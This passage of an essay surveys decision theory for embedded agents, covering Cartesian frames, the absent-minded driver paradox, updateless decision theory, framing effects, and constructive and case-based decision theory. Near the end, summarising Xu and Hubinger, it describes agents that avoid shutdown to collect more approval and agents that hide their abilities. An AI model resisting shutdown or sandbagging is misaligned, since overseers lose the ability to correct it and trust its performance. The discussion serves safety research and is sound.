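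To observe whether the number is prime, the AI would need to be able to combine any two rows, following one if the number is prime and the other if it isn't. Following "say 'prime' without thinking" if it is prime and "say 'not prime' without thinking" if it isn't would give "right, cool" in both columns. No such row exists, so the AI can't observe whether the number is prime.

If we use a coarser description that leaves out heat, the last two rows become duplicates of the two above them, and the four that remain cover every combination of right and wrong answers. The AI can therefore combine any two rows, and can observe whether the number is prime. Leaving out detail never removes an ability to observe, because a row that combines two others still does so after we delete some of the detail.

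In the detailed table, the AI can't observe whether the number is prime, even though it can answer correctly every time. This is because it can't answer correctly and stay cool. The Newsletter calls the definition "very black-or-white", because one missing combination is enough to make a fact unobservable. If we remove the two rows in which the AI stays cool, it can observe whether the number is prime. Giving an agent more options can therefore make a fact unobservable to it.

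Still, the example matters for embedded agents because their thinking is a physical process. Basing a choice on a fact leaves traces that making the same choice unconditionally doesn't. In a description detailed enough to include all these traces, a real agent might observe almost nothing. The usual picture of an agent receiving inputs and then acting seems to fit only descriptions that omit the traces. Leaving them out is harmless unless something else in the world responds to them, such as the interviewer who reads an applicant's source code before hiring a security guard.

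### Control and observation over time

A Cartesian frame has no built-in notion of time, but its rows can be policies and its worlds can be whole histories. The Newsletter uses chess as an example. Suppose Alice moves, Bob replies, and Alice moves again, and each considers only two moves at every turn. There are then eight possible histories.

At the start, Alice's policy is a first move and a response to each of Bob's two possible replies, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 rows. Bob's policy is a reply to each of her first moves, which gives four columns. Alice controls her first move. She can't observe Bob's reply, because only her second move can depend on it.

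To represent Alice's position after Bob's reply, we treat her first move as part of the environment, which Garrabrant calls *externalising* it. Each of the four columns is now a combination of Alice's first move and Bob's reply. Each row specifies a second move for each combination, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rows. Alice can observe Bob's reply, but she no longer controls her first move.

We can represent each time by a partition that groups histories that are the same up to that time. After Alice's first move there are two groups of four histories, after Bob's reply there are four groups of two, and at the end each history is in its own group. Later partitions are finer because histories that are the same up to Bob's reply are also the same up to Alice's first move.

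Garrabrant's general result is that as the partition becomes finer, the agent can only lose control and gain observations. If Alice can ensure something later, no matter what has already happened, she could have ensured it from the start by planning to respond in the same way, so she never gains control. She gains observations because her remaining choices can depend on everything that has happened so far.

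Waiting and using a coarser description can therefore both make more facts observable. Waiting can reduce the agent's control, though it keeps the same worlds in the table. A coarser description changes those worlds but doesn't change the agent's control over coarse features.

### What the table takes for granted

Frames assume that the agent can choose any row. But as Demski and Garrabrant point out, an embedded agent takes only one action, so it isn't clear what choosing a better action than the others would mean. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* treats free choice as basic instead of explaining it. Shah concludes that we can't apply frames directly to deterministic physical laws, and that frames describe what agency looks like "from the inside". As the atmosphere example shows, the definition doesn't identify which things are agents.

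Newcomb's problem shows how much depends on this assumption. Garrabrant and colleagues draw the usual table, with columns for whether the opaque box contains money. In that table, the agent controls how many boxes it takes but not what is in them. If the predictor is perfect, we could also draw a table with one column, in which taking one box leads to a million dollars and taking both leads to a thousand. In this second table, the agent also controls whether the opaque box is full. Both tables are Cartesian frames, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them.

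A frame must also contain a possible world for every combination of row and column. Suppose two identical robots always make the same move. If one robot's moves are the rows and the other's are the columns, the frame needs worlds where their moves differ. We could treat the pair as a single agent instead, but only if we knew before drawing the table that their moves always match.

Jeffrey's theory doesn't identify the propositions an agent can make true. A frame identifies them as the sets of worlds the agent can ensure. But these sets follow from the list of rows, so whoever draws the table has already decided what the agent can do.

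The 2021 paper doesn't include probabilities either, so it can't yet express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest adding probabilities to the environments, which would let us ignore a very unlikely meteor. But if each column had a single probability for all rows, the dispute about which columns are independent of the act would return.

In a review published with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Ben Pace values the theory for making precise what it means to have more or less agency, in terms of which facts someone can force to be true. He adds that he has no agency over a fact he can't imagine being false, and he applies this to mathematical and logical claims too. Those claims are difficult for the theory because it starts from a given set of possible worlds, including worlds that never come about. Garrabrant has said that logical uncertainty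 doesn't fit well with this starting point, and he considers extending frames to cover it a major open problem.

For example, the columns "prime" and "not prime" are both possible if the AI might receive different numbers. But suppose it has received 91 and hasn't yet worked out that 91 = 7 × 13. It needs both columns to represent its uncertainty, although there is no possible world where 91 is prime. Someone who knew the answer would leave out the "prime" column, but the AI can't until it finishes the calculation. Nesov's agent has possible worlds only where it has proved something about its actions, so its list of worlds can change as it reasons. A frame's list is fixed from the start, as is the set of possibilities in Garrabrant's later finite factored sets.

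## The absent-minded driver, and choosing a policy instead of acting in a state

In a Cartesian frame, as in Savage's table, the agent chooses a row once and exactly one column is true. But if an agent has a poor memory, a single decision may take effect in two situations that the agent can't tell apart.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who sits in a bar planning his way home. To get home (payoff 4), he has to take the second exit off the highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0). If he takes neither, he will spend the night in a motel at the end of the highway (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

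Suppose he can only plan to leave or plan to continue. If he plans to leave, he will take the first exit and get 0, so he should plan to continue and get 1. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, since his plan takes him past both. Leaving now is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, or 2 on average, so he wants to change his plan. His preferences haven't changed, and he knew all along that he would reach an exit. If he then reflects that he would also have left at the first exit, he will conclude that he must be at the first exit and should continue after all.

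He can do better by tossing a coin at each exit. If he continues with probability *p* each time, the plan is worth

V(*p*) = (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 4 + *p*² × 1 = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The driver's expected payoff is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is 4/3. A fair coin gives 5/4. He has to toss the coin at each exit, because a single toss in the bar would only choose between always continuing, which is worth 1, and always exiting, which is worth 0.

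The driver's two choices are correlated only because of his bad memory, as Yudkowsky's wiki page *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out. Unlike Newcomb's problem, the dilemma has no predictor.

### Two calculations with different answers

The driver who has planned to continue with probability 2/3 always reaches the first exit, and he reaches the second on two-thirds of his trips. So when he sees an exit, Piccione and Rubinstein find it natural for him to give a probability of 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6 to its being the first. Call this probability α. If he continues with probability *p* from now on, he can expect 4*p* − 3*p*² from the first exit and 4 − 3*p* from the second. The average is

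W(*p*) = α(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3*p*)

W is highest at *p* = (7α − 3)/(6α), which is 1/3 when α is 0.6. By this calculation, switching to 1/3 is worth 1.8 and keeping to 2/3 is worth 1.6. The driver would keep to his plan only if he were certain he was at the first exit.

The calculation goes wrong because it uses two values of *p* at once. The figure of 0.6 is correct only if he continued with probability 2/3 at any earlier exit, but the payoffs are calculated as if he uses 1/3 from now on. He reasons the same way at both exits, so if this argument leads him to use 1/3 at one, he also uses it at the other and averages V(1/3) = 1 per trip.

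He could try to correct this by revising α. If he uses *p* = 1/3, α should be 3/4, and the formula then gives *p* = 1/2. With *p* = 1/2, α should be 2/3, and the formula gives *p* = 5/12. Repeating this converges to *p* = 4/9, which Piccione and Rubinstein find is the only plan he would not want to change at an exit.

He could also let α vary with *p* in the formula. Since α = 1/(1 + *p*), W(*p*) becomes 2V(*p*)/(1 + *p*), which is highest when *p* is about 0.53. A commenter on Wei Dai's online essay *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) explains that this counts some trips twice, because a trip that ends at home or at the motel reaches two exits but yields only one payoff.

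| Method | Probability of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Decide at the exit, with α fixed at 0.6 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| Decide at the exit, revising α until it settles | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Decide at the exit, with α varying with *p* | 0.53 | 1.28 |

### Holding the other exit fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They argue that at an exit the driver "can determine the action only there" (quoted in Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*). He also knows that he reasons the same way at both exits. So he should take his behaviour at the other exit as given and work out what is best at this one. A choice is *action-optimal* if it is best given that he makes the same choice at the other exit.

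Suppose he continues with probability *c* at the other exit. He is then at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + *c*), so leaving now is worth 4*c*/(1 + *c*) and continuing now is worth (4 − 2*c*)/(1 + *c*).

| Probability of continuing at the other exit | Leave now | Continue now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

Below 2/3 he should continue for certain, and above 2/3 he should leave for certain. At 2/3 he is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same test and proved that the best plan always passes it. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board constructs a counterexample for cases where an agent's information doesn't sort its decision points into separate groups.

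However, passing the test is only a weak recommendation. *The Absentminded Driver* (Schwarz 2008) objects that if the driver expects to use 2/3 at the other exit, every choice at this one is worth 1.6, so the driver has no reason to choose 2/3 here. He would be just as indifferent at the other exit, so it is unclear why he should be certain that he uses 2/3 there. The test also doesn't rank the other options, and he would need a ranking if he had only a fair coin and a few biased ones.

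If the driver has no coin, neither plan passes the test. If he expects to continue at the other exit, he should leave at this one, and if he expects to leave there, he should continue here. Yet planning to continue is clearly better than planning to leave. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this case, and they don't see why rational behaviour should depend on having a coin.

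Bad plans can also be action-optimal. Suppose the payoffs are instead 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 4 at the motel. Always continuing is worth 4. But if the driver expects to leave at the other exit, he must be at the first one now, and continuing would only take him to the exit worth 0. Always leaving is therefore action-optimal, though it is worth only 1. Aumann and colleagues answer that because of the driver's absent-mindedness, "coordination can take place only before he starts out". If so, the driver selects the good plan while he is still in the bar, and his reasoning at the exit only gives him no reason to change it.

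Piccione and Rubinstein also question holding the driver's choice at the other exit fixed. He knows that he faces identical circumstances at both exits, so changing his mind at one seems to be evidence that he also changes it at the other. A causal decision theorist can reply that the driver should ignore this evidence, since his choice now doesn't cause the other one. The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, so anyone who rejected the causal answer there will want a different account of the driver.

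Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, attributes the paradox to how the problem is formulated. He thinks a problem should never have one agent face two decisions on the same trip that he can't tell apart. In his version, the driver becomes two agents, and chance determines which of them acts first. If both behave alike, they again settle on 2/3. But as Piccione and Rubinstein point out, the game has another equilibrium, where one agent always leaves and the other always continues. They average 2, because half the time the one who continues comes first and they get home. Splitting the driver in two therefore allows an average that he can't achieve alone, because he has nothing to tell him which agent to be.

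### Beliefs about one's own location

The driver has *self-locating uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about where or when one is in the world. He could have it even if he knew everything that would happen on the trip. If a reliable friend told him he would reach the motel, he would know that the trip takes him past both exits, but he still wouldn't know which one he was at.

"I am at the second exit" does not work well as a state in a decision table. Piccione and Rubinstein note that Savage's states do not depend on the act, but the driver reaches the second exit only by continuing at the first. Milano and Perea's *Rational updating at the crossroads* (2024) adds that Savage's states are mutually exclusive, but a single trip can include both exits.

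They show that we can recover proper states by changing the story so that being absent-minded at an exit means driving past without noticing it. Each state then specifies which exits the driver misses.

| | Misses neither | Misses only the first | Misses only the second | Misses both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to continue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plan to leave | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

When he notices an exit, he can rule out the last column, but both plans have the same payoff there, so his ranking of them doesn't change. This is a well-behaved decision problem, but it replaces the original one, where he notices every exit and then forgets it.

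In the original story, people disagree about what the driver should believe at an exit. The same dispute arises in the *Sleeping Beauty* problem, where researchers wake someone once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking. *Thirders* count wakings, so they give heads a probability of 1/3. *Halfers* keep it at 1/2, because she knew she would wake up either way. If the driver tosses a fair coin at each exit, thirders give a probability of 2/3 that he is at the first exit, and halfers give 3/4.

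Schwarz shows that the paradox disappears for halfers if the driver also assumes he will use the same coin at both exits. The expected payoff at an exit is then 4*p* − 3*p*², the same as it was in the bar. A halfer gives each complete trip its ordinary probability however many exits it reaches, so a trip that reaches both exits isn't counted twice.

Counting twice can be correct, though. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry consider a passenger who can buy a $30 lottery ticket at each of two exits. Each ticket pays $100 if the trip goes all the way to the end, and the trip continues past each exit with probability 1/2. A ticket bought at the first exit loses $5 on average, since the chance of going all the way is 1/4. A ticket bought at the second exit gains $20 on average, and the passenger gets there half the time, so buying at every exit gains $5 per trip on average. The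 passenger is right to count both exits because a ticket is for sale at each one.

Milano and Perea use bets offered at exits to argue against halfers. Suppose the driver continues with probability 2/3 and, when he sees an exit, still gives probability 2/3 to avoiding the disastrous area. With invented stakes, he could accept these bets.

| | He avoids the area | He ends up there |
|---|---|---|
| One bet in the bar | wins 1.9 | loses 3.1 |
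| A bet at each exit he reaches | loses 1 | wins 3 |
| Total | 1.9 − 2 = −0.1 | −3.1 + 3 = −0.1 |

Each bet looks good when he considers it, but together they lose 0.1 whatever happens. At an exit, a thirder would give a probability of 0.8 to avoiding the area, and would refuse the second kind of bet.

But the halfer loses only if he evaluates the bet at each exit separately. If he remembers that accepting here means accepting at every exit he reaches, he will calculate 2/3 × (−2) + 1/3 × 3 = −1/3 and refuse. Milano and Perea accept serious drawbacks to keep the driver's bets consistent. They recommend continuing with probability 0.53, which averages less per trip than 2/3, and they admit that if the driver could bind himself in the bar, committing to either plan would seem irrational.

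So it doesn't seem possible to choose the right beliefs here without also choosing a decision rule. *Lost memories and useless coins* (Schwarz, 2015) finds that the four ways of combining halving or thirding with evidential or causal decision theory lead to four different solutions. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies two combinations from the literature: a form of halving with evidential decision theory, and a form of thirding with causal decision theory.

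### Evaluating the policy

Dai asks why the driver doesn't remember or recompute the best plan at each exit and carry it out. Dai's updateless decision theory essentially recommends this. Dai writes the trip as a program that can run the driver's decision procedure up to twice, with a fresh random string each time, and then returns the payoff. The procedure computes the rule that gives the whole program the highest payoff, averaged over the random strings. That rule is to exit on a third of the strings. As before, the procedure controls a constant program, but now it does so at two places on the same road.

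An updateless agent chooses a policy that maps each observation it might make to an action. The driver can make only one relevant observation, "here is an exit", so his policy is a single number, *p*. He evaluates it with V(*p*), which doesn't contain α. The two exits are steps in the same trip, and he never has to treat them as alternative states. Aumann and colleagues' bad plan isn't a problem either, because the agent compares policies directly instead of checking whether each is stable.

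A commenter on Dai's essay accepts that this works but finds it unsatisfying as an account of belief, because it doesn't use the probability of being at the first exit. Dai suspects this is one reason Aumann and colleagues didn't adopt it. This doesn't seem a serious defect, because the driver can still have such a probability and use it to answer questions about where he is, as long as he doesn't also use it to overrule a policy that already takes both exits into account.

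For an agent that forgets nothing and faces no predictors, choosing a policy instead of acting in a state makes no difference. What it would do if it saw rain affects only the cases where it sees rain, so under the best policy it does what it would have chosen after updating on the rain. Piccione and Rubinstein cite the general result that with perfect recall, a plan is best in advance if and only if the agent never has reason to change it.

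Choosing a policy has a drawback when an agent learns which case it is in and its policy also affects what happens in another. In Nesov's *counterfactual mugging*, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on tails. The policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays, even though it has seen tails and knows that it will get nothing in return.

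To act this way, the agent must keep giving heads a weight of 0.5 after seeing that the coin landed tails. It never updates its *prior*, the probabilities it starts with, and evidence affects its actions only through the policy. This seems especially strange if the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, because the agent must then give weight to a case it has since shown to be contradictory. The agent also needs a prior that covers every observation it might make, but embedded agents keep discovering possibilities they had never considered. Savage thought choosing one policy for a whole life was beyond human powers, and an updateless agent must do something close to that.

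This drawback doesn't apply to the driver, because he never learns which exit he is at. Rabinowicz, in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, accepts that the driver evaluates plans differently once he is on the road, but argues that he only appears to be in danger of abandoning his plan. Choosing a policy is therefore much easier to defend for the driver than for someone who has just watched the coin land tails.

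### Getting the same policy from beliefs

Some recent work tries to keep causal decision theory and reach the best policy by changing what the agent believes about its location. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from the idea that in Newcomb's problem, you might be a simulation that the predictor is running. If you are, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If you aren't, it costs you $1,000. With a probability of 0.5 for each, taking one box is better by

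0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

Cooper and colleagues ask whether this can work in general. They describe how others depend on the agent with a function F, which gives the policy that another agent follows for each policy the first agent might choose. In one of their examples, Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, and she believes that her less decisive twin cooperates with probability

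F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

Dorothea can treat her twin as someone who simulates her three times, takes the majority choice with probability 5/6, and otherwise does the opposite. The twin decides twice and doesn't remember the first decision when making the second, so there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. If Dorothea reasons as a thirder, she assigns probability 1/7 to being the real one.

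If F is smooth enough, Cooper and colleagues can always assign beliefs so that the best policy is among those that causal decision theory allows. For some functions F with sudden jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will always do this. Even when the method works, causal decision theory may also allow worse policies, which is the problem Aumann and colleagues had. Dorothea's beliefs also seem to serve a different purpose from ordinary beliefs. She has no independent evidence that her twin is running simulations, and the main reason to assume so is that it leads to the right policy. Someone who already knows F can compare the policies without that assumption.

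### When decisions are enough

We can give each policy a value only if the payoff depends on nothing but the policy and chance. Yudkowsky calls problems that meet this condition *decision-determined*. Their payoffs depend on what the agent decides, or would decide in situations that may not arise, but not on how it reaches those decisions.

The driver's problem meets this condition. Two drivers who both continue with probability 2/3 have the same prospects, even if one found that number with calculus and the other got it from a friend. The function V therefore applies to every driver, however he arrives at his probability.

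The condition fails if someone reads an agent's program and pays it $1,000,000 only if it chooses the alphabetically first option *because* that option comes first. Suppose the options are "apple" and "banana". An agent that picks by alphabetical order takes the apple and gets the million. Another agent compares the two fruits, also takes the apple, and gets nothing. The same decision has two payoffs, so no function can assign one value to "take the apple". We could assign values to whole decision procedures instead, but an agent already using one procedure may not be able to choose another.

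No physical agent faces a strictly decision-determined problem, since thinking takes time and gives off heat. We can still treat a problem as decision-determined if these effects are too small to matter, as they are for a driver who needs a second to remember his plan.

Even then, a policy's value depends on the values of its outcomes. The driver's V(2/3) is 4/3 only because getting home is worth 4, the motel is worth 1, and the layout of the road determines how often that policy takes him to each. An updateless agent ranks policies instead of acts in states, but it still calculates that ranking from outcomes and a prior.

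## One operation described in two ways, and theories that start from acts

An updateless agent ranks policies by the values of their outcomes, so its choices may depend on how it describes those outcomes. McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, found this effect in people. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many of 100 patients survive each treatment, and others read how many die.

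| | Surgery: alive | Radiation: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 | 32 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 | 66 | 78 |

The survival and mortality figures contain the same information. Yet *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports that 18% of the 247 people who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality figures. Experienced physicians were no less affected than patients. Tversky and Kahneman think cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%.

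Under a theory that takes states and outcomes as given, this is an error, because surgery is the same act in both versions. Each participant read only one version, but the gap between the groups suggests that many would have chosen differently if they had read the other. Tversky and Kahneman call the broken rule *invariance*, and say it is so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it.

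However, some readers may have misunderstood the figures. Macchi and Zulato (2021) point out in *Numbers do not add up!* that the 32 deaths by the end of the first year include the ten during treatment. A reader who adds the figures together gets 108 deaths from surgery (10 + 32 + 66) and 101 from radiation (0 + 23 + 78), which makes surgery look worse. In an experiment with 180 students, they compared the original wording with one that gave the later deaths as "22 more" and "34 more".

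| Share choosing surgery | Survival figures | Mortality figures |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 64.4% | 22.2% |
| New wording | 73.3% | 71.1% |

In another of their experiments, about half the people who read the original mortality figures thought the numbers were wrong. Macchi and Zulato allow for other explanations, but their results suggest that much of the effect comes from misreading. If so, many people in the two groups believed they were choosing between different outcomes.

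### Programs instead of states

*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) argues that a theorist shouldn't assume other people divide up the world as the theorist does. Choices such as "buy 100 shares of IBM" don't come with a list of states, so the paper's theory starts with a language in which the agent can describe its choices.

- A *primitive test* is a yes/no question about the world, such as whether the economy will be strong next year. The agent can combine tests using "and" and "not".
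- A *primitive choice* is a simple act, such as buying the shares or having surgery.
- A program combines them in the form "if *t*, then do *a*, otherwise do *b*", where *t* is a test and *a* and *b* are primitive choices or other programs.

The agent ranks programs, and the theorist then constructs states and outcomes that represent the ranking. Karni's approach constructs only the states, using acts and outcomes that are already given.

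For McNeil's study, let *t* be the survival figures and *t*′ the mortality figures. Choosing surgery after reading the survival figures means preferring "if *t*, have surgery, otherwise do *a*" to "if *t*, have radiation, otherwise do *a*". The language doesn't require a person to treat *t* and *t*′ as equivalent. But each person has a *theory*, which is a set of tests they take to be obviously true. If a person's theory includes "90 live if and only if 10 die" and the other equivalences, that person must rank the treatments the same way in both versions.

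The main axiom is *cancellation*. It applies to two lists of programs of the same length that, however the tests turn out, lead to the same primitive choices, each the same number of times but perhaps in a different order. If every program on the first list except the last is at least as good as its counterpart on the second, then the last program on the second list must be at least as good as the last one on the first. Otherwise, you would prefer one collection to another with the same contents.

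| First list | Second list |
|---|---|
| If the tumour is small, have surgery, otherwise wait | If the tumour is small, have radiation, otherwise wait |
| If the tumour is small, have radiation, otherwise take a drug | If the tumour is small, have surgery, otherwise take a drug |

Each list contains surgery and radiation once each if the tumour is small, and waiting and the drug once each if it isn't. So if you prefer surgery in the top row, you can't prefer radiation in the bottom row, because your choice of treatment for a small tumour mustn't depend on what you would do about a large one.

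The axiom also rules out less obvious combinations of preferences. Suppose you prefer a ticket that pays £30 if it rains and £20 if it doesn't to one with these prizes swapped, and you have the same preference when the prizes are £20 and £10. This suggests that you think rain is more likely than not. Cancellation then rules out preferring "£10 if it rains, £30 if it doesn't" to "£30 if it rains, £10 if it doesn't".

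Blume and colleagues prove that an agent's ranking of programs satisfies their axiom if and only if some set of states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities represents it. If the agent can compare all its programs, the theorist can use one state for each combination of primitive-test answers that the agent's theory allows. If the agent can't compare some programs, the axiom has to be slightly stronger, and the states may also need to specify how the agent would complete its ranking. The theorist then treats the agent as partly uncertain about its own preferences.

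### How much the constructed states mean

These states are far from unique. Suppose surgery and waiting are the only primitive choices, and you rank four programs from best to worst.

1. Have surgery.
2. If the tumour is small, have surgery, otherwise wait.
3. If the tumour is small, wait, otherwise have surgery.
4. Wait.

The theorist can represent this ranking with any probability above 0.5 that the tumour is small and any utilities that make surgery better than waiting. Savage gets a unique probability only by requiring infinitely many states and preferences over every function from states to outcomes.

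The theorist may even need states that the agent has no words for. Blume and colleagues describe someone who prefers $50,000 to 100 shares of Google, and the shares to nothing. If the only outcomes are $50,000 and nothing, one state isn't enough, because the shares would have to be exactly as good as one of those outcomes. With two states, the shares can yield $50,000 in one and nothing in the other. We might call the states "Google is a good investment" and "Google is a bad investment", but this person's language contains no such test. The same representation could also describe someone who does think about whether Google is a good investment.

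The theorist can also count surgery in one state and surgery in another as different outcomes. Blume and colleagues therefore accept that we can interpret the numbers as beliefs and desires only if something outside their theory justifies the choice of outcomes. Maurice's holiday raises the same problem, because his preferences violate cancellation if "stay home" is one primitive choice but not if it is two. The theory gives no rule for deciding which it is.

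Starting from programs has advantages for an embedded agent. The agent needs preferences only over the programs it is considering, so it doesn't have to rank impossible gambles. It can also treat "91 is prime" as an open question until it works out the answer, even though no possible world makes this true. Blume and colleagues extend the theory to agents that also miss purely logical equivalences. But the agent still needs a fixed set of tests, and Blume and colleagues leave learning new tests to later work.

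Tests about the agent's own choice cause a different problem. The program "if I am going to take the five-dollar bill, take the ten, otherwise take the five" is grammatical, but nobody can carry it out. The theorist can leave such tests out of the language, but must first notice that they are about the agent. That may be difficult if a test concerns a predictor that runs a copy of the agent's program.

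### Scoring acts by remembered results

An agent could also avoid listing states by relying on its memory. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, propose that people choose acts that have worked well in similar situations. A *case* consists of a past problem *q*, the act *a* chosen in it and the result *r*. In a new problem *p*, the score of an act is

U(*a*) = *s*(*p*, *q*₁) × *u*(*r*₁) + *s*(*p*, *q*₂) × *u*(*r*₂) + …

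with one term for each remembered case where the agent chose *a*. The function *s* measures how similar two problems are and is never negative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor is choosing a treatment for a new patient and remembers four others.

| Past patient | Treatment | Utility of result | Similarity to new patient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | surgery | 8 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
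| Ben | surgery | −4 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Cara | radiation | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Dev | radiation | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Surgery scores 5.2 and radiation scores 4.6, so the doctor chooses surgery. The calculation still uses outcomes, but only ones the doctor remembers.

Because the score is a sum and not an average, remembering a mediocre result can raise an act's score. If the doctor also remembers a patient who had radiation with a result of 1 and a similarity of 0.8, radiation's score rises to 5.4, above surgery's, though its weighted average falls from 4.6 to 3.

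A treatment the doctor has never used scores zero, so zero is the doctor's *aspiration level*, the result they consider good enough. Suppose the doctor becomes more demanding and subtracts 5 from each utility in the table. Surgery now scores −1.8 and radiation −0.4, so the doctor tries something new. In Savage's theory, subtracting the same number from every utility never changes a choice. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Case-Based Optimization*, prove that an agent whose aspirations are ambitious but realistic will learn to choose the acts with the highest expected utility if it faces the same problem often enough.

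This result is reassuring for repeated decisions, but it doesn't help with an event that has never happened. A country deciding whether to give up its nuclear weapons, for example, may have no nuclear war in its memory to learn from. In *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (1996), Gilboa and Schmeidler let results of similar acts count as well, so results from an old kind of radiation can contribute to the score of a new kind. They also show that an agent's preferences determine an essentially unique similarity function, but to find it, we would need to know how the agent would rank its acts after every conceivable history of outcomes. *A Graph-based Similarity Function for CBDT* (2021) explains that the original model starts from a set of all the problems an agent may face. The theorist therefore still needs a long list of possibilities, even though the agent doesn't.

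Similarity also has to supply most of the information that other theories get from states and causes. Suppose an agent has faced Newcomb's problem twice. It found the million when it took one box and only $1,000 when it took both, so it will now take one box. A causal decision theorist would object that the contents are already fixed, but the agent's calculation has no way to include that fact. Demski and Garrabrant's security guard, who gets away with a random theft, would go wrong in a similar way unless the similarity function distinguished random thefts from planned ones. Whoever defines the function must already know that this difference matters.

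### Agents that value their own actions

An agent could also value its actions for their own sake. In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Xu and Hubinger assume a boundary between agent and environment and sort agents by what their utility function applies to.

| Utility depends on | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| the environment | an agent that wants more paperclips | its utility may be undefined if its theory of the world changes |
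| observations | an agent that wants a perfect virtual reality | it changes what it sees instead of the world |
| internal states | an agent that wants only to be happy | it may put wires in its own brain |
| actions | a robot that wants only to twitch | if it also values later actions, it has a reason to avoid being shut down |

Some agents belong to more than one group. For example, a utilitarian who refuses to break certain moral rules values both the environment and actions.

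An action-based agent may still have to describe outcomes. Xu and Hubinger consider an agent that wants a human overseer to approve of each of its actions. If it adds up the approval it expects over time, it will avoid being shut down so that it can get more approval later. It therefore has to predict what will happen to it, although it places no value on the world itself. They suggest that a safe agent might have to be *myopic*, caring only about the present step, but say that nobody yet understands myopia well enough to know whether it would be sufficient.

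We usually can't tell from behaviour what an agent values. Suppose Alice refuses to enter a perfect simulation because she values the environment. She would also refuse if she valued only her observations and intensely disliked the observation of going in. One exception is a world that contains only a switch. An agent that flips the switch every time can't value only its position, because it would then leave the switch alone once it was in the position it preferred. In most cases, though, "this agent values its actions" is a claim about how the agent works inside.

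Xu and Hubinger also discuss agents that value their own decision rule, the function from internal states to actions. In one of their examples, an agent tries to match an ideal rule for answering questions as closely as possible. Measuring how close it is usually requires giving more weight to the questions people are likely to ask. But people ask harder questions of a system that can answer them, so the agent may have a reason to hide its abilities. Valuing a decision rule can therefore also give an agent preferences about the world.

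They acknowledge that the boundary they started with isn't real. If an agent came to think of itself as the whole universe, a utility function on its decision rule would become a utility function on states of the environment.

### Whether decisions can have value on their own

The simplest proposal is to give each available decision a number, such as 2 for surgery and 1 for radiation, and choose the one with the highest number. An agent can do this even if it can't list the states of the world, doesn't know whether it is at the first or second exit, and doesn't know what its acts would lead to under the true laws of physics.

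One objection is that these numbers leave out the reasons for the choice. If a new trial finds that only 15 of 100 patients are alive five years after surgery, the agent can't work out from the numbers 2 and 1 whether to change them. Blume and colleagues' agent can do better, because it may already have ranked "if only 15 survive, have surgery, otherwise do *a*" against the same program with radiation. But it can do this only because it has a test for the trial's result, and the possible answers to its tests are coarse states. Twenty independent yes-or-no tests give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of answers.

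It seems unfair to call this smuggling, because the agent never has to go through the million combinations, and the tests are questions it can actually ask. The more serious limitation is that the theorist derives probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences. The theorist can use them to show that the preferences are consistent, but an undecided patient can't use them to decide which treatment to prefer and has to look at the survival rates instead.

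Valuing decisions one at a time can also be costly. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together.

- They could take a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000.
- They could take a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the combined options, everyone chose the better one. To see the mistake, someone has to combine the options' outcomes instead of valuing each of the four options separately.

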